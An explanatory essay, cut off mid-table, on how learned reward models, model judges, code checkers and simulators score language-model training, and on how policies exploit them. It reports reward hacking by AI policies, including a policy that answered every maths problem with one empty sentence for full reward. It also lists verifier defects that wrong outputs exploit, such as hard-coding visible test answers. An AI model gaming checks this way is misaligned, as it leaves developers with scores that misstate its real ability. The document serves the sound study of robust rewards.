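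The second model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to write and converse well, and no program could score that. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model for helpfulness. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 produced and judged the preference pairs. DeepSeek instructed it to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and then consider whether the candidates were helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. This left 66,000 pairs, none of them on reasoning questions, and the reward model trained on them in a single pass.

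Since the labels came from DeepSeek-V3, any stylistic bias in them could pass to the reward model and from there to R1. Discarding pairs judged close in quality made the labels cleaner, but it meant the reward model wasn't trained on such pairs. The outputs in a GRPO group may often be this close, because they all come from the same policy.

During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. A separate safety model scored the whole response. It had been trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, where each response was labeled safe or unsafe.

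DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues warn that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The published scores don't separate the last 400 steps from the first 1,300. AlpacaEval is also a rather weak check on the learned reward, because another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges the answers.

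Guo and colleagues report that rules held up well against reward hacking, as did language models that compare a short answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek therefore did not reject neural networks altogether.

### One curve without a control

The published evidence that the helpfulness reward led to hacking is a single graph in the supplement to the R1 paper. It plots the reward and the policy's success rate on Codeforces problems against the training step. The reward trends upwards while the success rate falls. The step axis runs to 700, the reward axis from 3 to 5, and the success rate axis from 0.28 to 0.36. Guo and colleagues give no readings from the curves, so the decline could be anything up to about eight percentage points.

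The graph is good evidence that coding ability can decline while the helpfulness score rises. It is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. Codeforces problems do not measure what the helpfulness model was trained to predict, so responses could have become more helpful to ordinary users even as coding ability fell. Training on conversational prompts might have reduced coding skill under any reward. Some of the change could also be chance, since there was only one run.

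To tell these explanations apart, DeepSeek would have needed a second run with the same starting checkpoint and prompts but a different reward, and human ratings of responses from both runs at regular intervals. Its reading of the graph is plausible because the curves resemble those that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 with a gold model, but the other explanations could have produced the same curves.

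Better-controlled evidence comes mostly from much smaller models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers' errors, including errors by model judges. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Two verdicts on every attempt

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents to operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tasks involved the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which programs check whether the agent achieved its goal. The agents' reward came either from OSWorld's checks or from one of three model judges, which based their verdicts on screenshots of each attempt. Two of the judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, already existed, and the paper introduced the third,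 SeekJudge.

The researchers also recorded whether each training attempt passed the rules, whichever reward was in use. J is the pass rate under the reward in use, and G is the pass rate under the rules. The table shows the changes in J and G over 75 training steps for an 8-billion-parameter policy, in percentage points and averaged over the three kinds of task.

| Reward used in training | Rise in J | Rise in G | Rise in J not confirmed by the rules | J − G at the start | J − G at the end |
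|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

This design measures hacking much more directly than DeepSeek's graph, which compares the reward for one quality with performance on another. Here the judge and the rules assess the same attempts at the same tasks, so an easy batch raises both pass rates. Tracking changes in the gap between those rates also removes the effect of any constant strictness or leniency. OS-Themis passed far fewer attempts than the rules did, but the gap barely changed during training. A widening gap means that the policy's outputs have shifted towards those that the judge accepts and the rules reject. The rules did not influence the updates in the judges' runs, so training did not favour attempts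 that the rules wrongly passed.

By this measure, the policy trained with CUAJudge hacked its reward heavily. Only about a sixth of the rise in its CUAJudge pass rate also appeared under the rules. At the end, at least 17.7% of attempts must have passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. The true share may be larger, because 17.7% is the gap between the two pass rates, and any attempts that failed CUAJudge but passed the rules narrow that gap.

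Another experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They gave a version of CUAJudge the one screenshot that showed whether an attempt had succeeded, then added more screenshots from the same attempt. With more screenshots, the judge accepted attempts more often, and its precision (the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded) fell from 56% to 45%. A policy could exploit this by taking more steps, but the researchers did not test whether any policy did.

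Even so, G rose under all three judges. On average, none of these runs reached overoptimisation within 75 steps, and the policy trained with CUAJudge improved even while hacking. A reward with a low hacking figure is not necessarily a good one, since G rose by only 5.0 points under OS-Themis, about as little as under CUAJudge.

The rules are sometimes wrong. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, a judge built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex disagreed with the rules 71 times. A person who rechecked those 71 attempts, without knowing which verdict was which, agreed with the judge on 48. Some of the unconfirmed rise may therefore be real successes that the rules missed. The comparison also favours SeekJudge. Before training, Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rules to fit the formula that converts SeekJudge's ratings into a reward, which pulled its scores towards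 the rules. They used the other two judges' verdicts unchanged.

Surprisingly, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on more of the tasks held out of training than agents trained on the rules did. The difference was 3.3 percentage points on average over two policies and the three kinds of task, with a standard error of 1.15. The researchers used the rules to score both groups in this test, so lenient judging cannot explain the difference.

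SeekJudge gives graded scores with credit for individual steps, whereas the rules only pass or fail an attempt. This difference may help explain SeekJudge's advantage, but a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge also beat the rules, by 35.9% to 30.4%, in the one setting where the researchers tried it. Overfitting may also contribute, since there were at most 24 training tasks of each kind and the agents trained on the rules did best on those tasks. Whatever the reason, a reward that the policy hacks slightly can still produce a better policy than one that matches the final test exactly.

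### Rewards for single steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and gave them up. These models score each reasoning step, so a lucky final answer does not earn full reward. Guo and colleagues report that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to establish whether a step is correct. Labels from models were often not good enough, and labels from people did not scale. They also state that a learned process reward inevitably leads to hacking, though they publish no measurements of this. They still found such models good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, where the policy does not train on the scores.

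In a small-scale experiment reported in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. They tried two reward models. A Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its last estimate. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score.

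With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The response's single step made no mathematical claim and contained no error, so its lowest step score was perfect.

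The Skywork model rewarded long, elaborate solutions, so the researchers tested how much of the score came from the wording. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, and the mean reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's mean reward was 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. Most of the other 57% must have come from mathematics that did not lead to the right answer, because accuracy on the training problems was below 4%.

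Tests before training had shown little sign of this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average, which suggested that style hardly mattered. The Qwen model had passed a harder test, in which the researchers used the reward model's gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, the best string for the small Skywork model raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92, while the best string for the Qwen model slightly lowered its average score. The Qwen model was nevertheless the one that failed completely within 100 steps of ordinary training.

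The set-up made reward hacking likely. AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size, so it had almost no chance of raising its reward by solving more of them. An answer matcher would have given zero reward to every answer in nearly every group, so the policy would have learned very little.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, does not have this problem. It used a process reward model to score whole solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K, most of which the policy could already solve. The policy's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

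### Stopping early

To limit the damage from an unreliable reward, DeepSeek trained with preference rewards for only 400 steps, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero on rules alone. Guo and colleagues say they generally handle tasks without a reliable reward this way, with supervised training on human-annotated data followed by only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Stopping early also limits what the policy can learn, and they call scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

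Training against a learned reward can fail even within a few hundred steps. The Qwen process reward model failed within 100. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, policies trained on maths problems against a judge that answered yes or no collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into giving empty answers, and this behaviour was entrenched within about 170 steps. The judge was given the correct answers for comparison, so it belongs to the second kind of reward that DeepSeek had found robust. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. The policies learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

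Step counts from different experiments are only roughly comparable, because batch sizes and learning rates vary. Even so, no fixed number of steps seems to suit every reward. To know when to stop training, developers need a measure of quality that the policy is not being trained on, such as DeepSeek's Codeforces problems or OSWorld's rules.

### Better, fresher or more reward models

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. There is therefore little evidence on how well the other remedies work.

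Developers could start from a more robust reward model, but size is a poor guide when choosing one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit a weakness. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Every model had at least one weak category, and the lowest score in any category was 21%. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the decline, which is consistent with this result because they compared sizes within one design and one dataset, while the models in *HARVE* come from different developers and also differ in their data and training.

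Refreshing the reward model on the policy's latest outputs addresses the cause of the problem more directly. Li and co-workers, whose study is included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, tried something close to a single refresh. They found tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found other tokens that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. A refresh protects against known exploits, but a longer run would give the policy more time to find new ones.

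Ensembles score each output with several reward models and take the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation. An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models for this reason, though they did not try it. For instance, a model that estimates the chance of success ought to give a low score to a sentence that merely announces a solution.

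Model judges seem to share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading judges was worth only about two independent votes. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. With that correlation, the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3, however many judges the developers add. Kohli also found that cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and nine independent judges. Another group had more success with a method that allows for shared errors, but neither group tested its method in reinforcement learning.

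Agrawal and co-workers instead restricted when the learned score counts. In their revised method, a checker supplies the reward whenever at least one output in a group is right, and the process reward model supplies it only when every output is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, this avoided the hacking that had occurred when the process reward model was the whole reward. The method works only for tasks with a checkable answer, so it could not have replaced the helpfulness model that DeepSeek trained for writing and conversation.

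## What can be inspected in a learned reward model, and what in a program?

Developers often have no alternative to a learned reward model for writing and conversation, so it matters how much they can find out about one before they train a policy against it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give two reasons to examine the reward directly in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. First, when a trained policy misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short. Second, they expect goals to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict which turns the driver will take.

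Nobody can work out a reward model's rule by reading its weights, but people can test it on examples, trace which parts of an input affect its score, search for outputs it scores very highly, and study its internal activations.

### Accuracy on chosen pairs

The usual test counts how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The result depends heavily on which pairs the test contains. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six open reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong responses. The right response typically has the better formatting in Easy pairs, both have the same formatting in Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the better formatting in Hard pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

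| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| QRM | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 | 69.5 |
| URM | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 | 70.5 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 70.1 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |

The first five models' averages are within a point of each other, but their Hard scores differ by up to ten points. Tulu does best on the Easy pairs and worst on the Hard ones, where it prefers the well-formatted wrong response about two-thirds of the time. A developer who saw only the averages would not know that formatting influences all six models.

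Splitting a test set this way can show that a model makes a particular kind of error, but it doesn't explain the error. It also can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include.

### Which parts of the input matter

Michaud and colleagues tried to explain learned reward functions with saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output reacts to a small change in each part of its input. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

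In their simplest test, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from two images, taken before and after each move. They used the true reward as the label, so the data had no noise from human judgments. A correct rule needs both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it.

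The saliency map, here the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel, showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule, which returns 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. The two rules give the same outputs on the training data because an agent that covers the only goal block also hides it. To test this, they made images that the game could not produce. When they removed the goal block, the network returned nearly 1. When they added a second goal and let the agent cover one of the two, it returned nearly 0. With many goals on the grid, it returned a negative number.

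In another test, a network predicted points in the Atari game Seaquest, and its output depended most on the part of the screen that displays the score. A similar network for Breakout relied on the ball instead, because Breakout updates the score display one step too late to help. Both networks learned incidental features of their training data even though their labels were accurate.

Finding a wrong rule did not let the researchers predict what would happen in training. They built a grid that always had two goals, on which the first network's scores were badly wrong, but policies trained on those scores did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network returned roughly 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Similarly, in Seaquest, removing the score display made the network's predictions much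 noisier, but a policy trained on them earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward in the same display-free game.

Saliency maps treat every change in score as equally important, but training depends mostly on how the rewards rank outcomes. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy the same, while a tiny change that swaps the best outcome with the second best can alter what the policy does. Michaud and colleagues also note that the grid network would fail completely if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, because the network would reward the agent for reaching it. No saliency map would reveal this unless someone had already thought of such an object. They caution that their methods could create a false sense of security, since the methods can reveal problems but cannot guarantee that none remain.

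### Searching for the extremes

Saliency maps need an input to start from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a search for the answers that reward models score highest and lowest. Ten open reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covered every one-token answer, it found each model's highest and lowest scores for answers of that length to this question.

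Reward models with similar leaderboard results scored words quite differently. One developer's Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to variants of "love", while its Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom". The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of program code, but its second-lowest to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected examples of preference data, so that a model learns to give the words themselves lower scores.

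They also compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the volunteers agreed on about 65%. Chance would give 50%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, and the average model ranked it about 6,600th. The volunteers are not a representative sample, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the models' errors.

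Complete searches are impossible for longer answers, since two tokens from Gemma's vocabulary already make 66 billion combinations and a typical response has hundreds of tokens. The researchers instead used the reward model's gradients to guide the search, which finds very high scores but doesn't show that they are the highest. In one result from this search, a small Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6 and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" a score of 9.0. The asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, a common formatting notation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that size means a 99% chance that an annotator would prefer the version with asterisks.

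### Biases that the preference data do not contain

Developers make a reward model by further training an existing language model, and some of that model's tendencies survive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up the difference between "love" and "freedom" with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. It uses a psychologists' word list that separates agency (words such as "success" and "skills") from communion ("love", "friends"). On questions about the best thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included on average five communion words and no agency words, while those of a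 Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The original Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before anyone trained reward models from them. To rule out differences in data or method, the researchers trained their own reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the gap. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000, although nobody has measured how such a gap behaves in a model the size of DeepSeek's. In one pair of reward models from another group, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that group's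 method deliberately preserves abilities of the original model.

Someone auditing the preference data could not have predicted the difference between the two reward models, even by reading all 77,000 comparisons, because both models had learned from the same ones. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores for one-word answers and trained no policies, so it is still unknown how strongly the bias would affect a policy's ordinary writing.

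### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature matches something a person can name. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the formatting errors on RM-Bench.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. Features were ranked by how much, and how consistently, their activation rose with formatting. Each reward model then scored the benchmark with its ten highest-ranking features set to zero. Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across the six models. It fell by 5.1 points on the Easy pairs, where good formatting had helped the models pick the right response, and by only 1.0 on the Normal pairs.

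This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because changing the features changed the model's preferences in the predicted direction. But the ten features explain only about 30% of the accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard pairs. The models' average accuracy was 41.9 points higher on the Easy pairs before the change and 29.5 points higher afterwards. Even after the change, Tulu chose the wrong response in more than half of the Hard pairs.

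This method falls well short of reading a rule, for three reasons. First, the autoencoders came from the original Llama model and could reconstruct the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, not in the later layers, where the network combines formatting with meaning. Even in the early layers, replacing the activations with their reconstructions moved the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. Second, feature names can mislead. One feature responded to the double asterisks of bold type, but another language model labeled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Third, a feature can have different effects in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues suppressed features found in Skywork in Tulu, Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy pairs.

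*SAFER* (2025) looks for sparse features related to safety and tests whether they are useful for poisoning and cleaning preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse features into the reward model itself, so developers can attribute a score to particular features and adjust their weights.

A simpler way to make a score more transparent is to train a reward model to rate named attributes, such as correctness and helpfulness, separately before combining the ratings. Developers can then see which attribute raised the total. But a network still produces each rating, and a high rating for correctness means only that the response resembles those that raters marked as correct. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the token search by Christian and colleagues, works this way. Its highest-scoring answer for the greatest thing, person or concept was the book *Gödel,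 Escher, Bach*.

### A maths checker in ten lines

The short Python program below could score the earlier problem of summing the primes below 20, where the reference answer is 77.

```
 1  def reward(output, reference):
 2      found = re.findall(r"Final answer:\s*(.+)", output)
 3      if not found:
 4          return 0
 5      answer = found[-1].strip().rstrip(".").replace(",", "")
 6      try:
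 7          value = Fraction(answer)
 8      except ValueError:
 9          return 0
10      return 1 if value == Fraction(reference) else 0
```

Line 2 finds each occurrence of "Final answer:" in the output and collects the text that follows, up to the end of the line. If there are none, line 4 returns a reward of 0. Line 5 takes the last answer and removes spaces at the ends, a closing full stop and any commas, so that "1,077" becomes "1077". Line 7 turns the result into an exact fraction, so that 77, 77.0 and 154/2 are the same number. If the text isn't a number, line 9 returns 0. Line 10 returns 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 if not.

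A reader can work out from these lines that an output earns a reward of 1 exactly when the text after the last "Final answer:" is, once tidied, a way of writing 77 that Python's Fraction function accepts. Nothing earlier in the output affects the reward. The searches and tests described above cannot give such a complete description of a reward model.

The reader can also find out why an output failed. An output with no marker stops at line 4, and one with a wrong number gets to line 10. An output that ends with "Final answer: seventy-seven" stops at line 9, and so does one with the number in bold type, because Fraction can't interpret the asterisks. These last two are false negatives, and the developer can see which line to change. If a reward model gives a response 1.1 where the developer expected 2.3, the developer has no equivalent line to look at.

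The code should give the same reward each time it runs, because it uses no random numbers, clock or other computer. But the reward can depend on the version of Python. Python 3.12 began to accept spaces around the slash in a fraction, so "154 / 2" earns a reward of 1 in that version and 0 in Python 3.11. Reproducing a reward therefore requires a record of the software version as well as the code.

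### Fuzzing the verifier before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many awkward inputs to find where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes verifiers before any policy trains on them. The study covers maths answers, small Python functions, and tool calls, which are JSON requests that a model writes to make other software do something, such as schedule a meeting.

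For each kind of task, Ray wrote one verifier with deliberate bugs of the sort that programmers commonly make, and one stricter verifier. A generator then altered answers to simple tasks in known ways, so that it was clear in advance whether each output was right. Both verifiers scored the same outputs, and the software saved every pair of verdicts. An output that the buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects points directly to something that needs fixing. These are some of the defects:

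| Verifier | Defect | Wrong output that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number in the output | Mentions the right number, then gives another as the final answer |
| Maths | Compares numbers too loosely | Gives a wrong number close to the right one |
| Tool call | Checks only that the required fields exist | Names the wrong tool, or fills the fields with wrong values |
| Tool call | Keeps only one value when a field appears twice | Contains two conflicting values for the same field |
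| Code | Accepts printed text as proof | Prints the expected answer without returning it |
| Code | Runs only the tests that are visible | Hard-codes the answers to those tests |

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none.

Ray then added the stricter checks one at a time to see which mattered. The buggy verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong maths answers. Requiring a final-answer marker cut this to 28. Checking for contradictory final answers removed none of those 28, but comparing numbers exactly removed them all. For tool calls, checking the field values helped most, halving the accepted errors from 374 to 187 out of 500. For code, refusing to accept printed text cut the accepted errors from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden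 tests removed the rest.

These figures don't measure how often verifiers fail in practice, because Ray added the bugs deliberately. The strict verifiers' perfect scores also mean less than they seem to, because the generator drew on the same list of mistakes that those verifiers were designed to catch.

The tests of existing open-source software are smaller but more informative. Ray ran 100 maths outputs, 60 of them wrong, through the checker math-verify. It accepted all 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Those ten outputs contained the correct number somewhere in the prose but not as a properly marked final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the developers want to reward. A second checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted all 40 right answers and none of the wrong ones, although it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify.

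A third program, jsonschema, failed to parse any of 80 wrong tool calls, so it accepted none of them and appeared to perform perfectly. It would presumably also have rejected correct tool calls in the same form, but the set contained none. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's error rates together with the number of outputs it could parse.

To test whether optimisation would find the bugs, Ray used two simple search methods that choose among fixed output templates using only the reward as feedback. One of them reached an average reward of 0.97 with the buggy maths verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the same outputs. When it searched against the strict verifier instead, the average reward and the strict acceptance rate were both about 0.91. Neither method uses a language model, and the templates already included the exploits. The experiment therefore shows that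 reward feedback favours false positives once something produces them, but not how quickly a real policy would produce them.

### Readable code can still be wrong

The ten-line checker contains at least three mistakes. Line 5 removes commas so that "1,077" will count as a number, but this also turns "7,7" into 77. If the correct answer is 77, a policy would earn full reward for writing "7,7", whether it meant two answers or 7.7 with a decimal comma, as many Europeans write it. The output "Final answer: 1/0" makes Fraction raise a division-by-zero error that line 8 does not catch, so the checker crashes, and the effect on training depends on the training software. For "Final answer: 1e999999999", Python would try to compute a number with a billion digits, which could stall the run.

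These mistakes come from what a library function accepts and from how a sensible clean-up step handles an unusual input, so they aren't visible in the checker's logic. A careful reader who knows Python well could find them, but most people would read the ten lines without noticing a problem. For this reason, Verma advises developers to test a reward on hand-made good, bad and near-miss outputs before training. A graph of the training loss would not reveal a bug in the reward, because it would look the same as a failure to learn.

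Longer programs are even harder to inspect. Someone could read a suite with thousands of tests, but perhaps no one has. Reading every test also wouldn't reveal a missing one, such as the n = 8 test that exposed the faulty prime function. Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. The OSWorld benchmark's rules were public and still produced the wrong verdicts described earlier.

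### What a score leaves out

Even a developer who understands the checker completely can't tell from a reward of 1 how the policy earned it. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

Verma gives an example from training a search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers. The reward was a sum of terms for correct answers, grounding in retrieved text, low cost and avoiding repeated searches. During training, the total looked healthy and the terms for grounding, cost and repetition improved, but the share of exactly correct answers fell. Each term came from an ordinary program that anyone on the project could read, yet the problem was not visible in the total.

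His remedy is to save a record of each rollout, meaning everything the policy wrote and did in one attempt. The record includes the text, the tool calls and a digest of what they returned, the total reward and each term in it, and whether the output broke off early or failed to parse. It also includes the version numbers of the reward code and the parser. With the text saved, developers can run a corrected checker over old outputs and list every verdict that changes. They can also ask questions that no one had in mind during the run, such as how often the agent answered without searching.

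Rollout logs can also contain errors, and there can be far too many for people to read. In veRL, a widely used training program, the reward function often receives only the policy's text and the reference answer. The logging code then has to extract the tool calls from the text with another parser, which may have bugs too. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million scored outputs, which would take one person ten years to read at one minute each, without stopping. Verma suggests keeping full logs for evaluations and, if there is too much to keep, only a sample for training. His advice comes from one practitioner's projects, and he did not compare runs with and without such logs.

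### Can developers test a reward model just as well?

A defender of learned rewards could reply that most of these checks do not depend on reading code. Ray's method compares verdicts on generated outputs, and a developer can do the same with a reward model. Sun and colleagues did so on a small scale when they added polite phrases to the rejected responses in a test set, which lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Developers can also log rollouts with either kind of reward. They can and should test both kinds before training, and a developer who never tests a checker may know less about it than one who has thoroughly tested a reward model.

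Programs and learned reward models differ in what a developer can do after finding a fault. If fuzzing shows that the ten-line checker accepts "7,7" as 77, the developer can trace the error to line 5 and work out which other outputs it affects. Removing commas only where they separate groups of three digits fixes every error of this kind, and a reader can confirm this from the code. A learned preference for bold type has no comparable location in the reward model. Suppressing ten features left most of the formatting gap, and in the study by Li and co-workers described earlier, judges that had learned to reject known exploits still accepted new ones.

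A clean test result is also weaker evidence for a network than for a short program. The Qwen process reward model mentioned in the previous section resisted a gradient-guided search for exploits, then gave full reward to a single empty sentence within 100 steps of training. A developer can rule out such surprises in a short checker by reasoning about every possible input, if they also account for the library functions it uses. This becomes harder as the code grows. For a test harness of many thousands of lines that starts other programs and waits for their results, developers have to rely on testing a sample of inputs, as they do with a network, although they can still trace each failure they find to its cause.

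## What changes when a simulator keeps the score?

An answer matcher needs a correct answer to compare with, and many tasks have none. Nobody can write down the correct way to run a shop for a month, or the correct joint movements for a robot arm that has to put a cup beside a plate. But if developers can simulate the shop or the arm, they can reward the policy for the result.

A simulator reward comes from two pieces of code. The first updates the state of a simulated world each time the policy acts:

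s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t, ε_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the policy's action and ε_t is random noise, such as the number of customers who turn up that day. The second piece turns the episode's final state into a number, R = g(s_T). Usually f is long and g is short. In an Atari game, f is the whole game program and g reads the points counter.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), for example, uses a physics engine to simulate a cheap robot arm on a table. One instruction is to place an object next to another. The attempt succeeds if three conditions hold for 5 seconds: the first object is within 2 inches of the second, it has moved at least 1 inch, and it is no longer touching the arm. The attempt fails if any other object moves more than 1 inch. The policy can send up to 900 commands in an episode, and any sequence that meets these conditions counts as a success.

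If the developers save the random seed and the list of actions, they can rerun an episode and examine the state at any step. They can also change one action and see what would have happened.

### A simulated shop

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothes shop that a language model runs for 30 to 365 simulated days. The model has 29 tools for tasks such as setting prices, shipping orders, giving refunds and buying stock. Nearly every tool call uses one operation. When the model runs out of operations for the current window, usually half a day, the clock advances to the next window. Simulated time therefore depends only on the model's actions, not on its speed. Demand follows a hidden formula that includes price, season and stock. Scripted events, such as a supplier's failure, disrupt the market.

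The reward is

R = 0.7 · business + 0.2 · reliability + 0.1 · continuity

The business term is (growth − z)/s, cut off at 0 and 1, where growth is the increase in the shop's net assets. The researchers ran scripted policies in the same shop to measure z, the growth under a script that attends every window but does nothing, and s, the difference between z and the best script's growth. Reliability is the average of the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled, and continuity is the share of windows attended. For example, a model whose growth is halfway between z and the best script's, and that ships 90% of orders on time, handles 70% of returns and attends every window, earns 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.61.

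If a program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra action that uses up a number changes the numbers for every later event, so next week's customers change even when the action had nothing to do with them. StoreBench prevents this by using a separate sequence for each purpose, which makes it easier to compare two policies under the same random conditions. Replaying the same actions reproduces the shop's ledger byte for byte, and an automatic test confirms this for every published version. Each run's record also includes the code version and digital fingerprints of the data.

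### Closing the exploits one at a time

None of this made the first version of the reward sound. Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 trials from that version and searched the code for loopholes. They list seven exploits, including these:

| Fault | What it made profitable | Fix |
|---|---|---|
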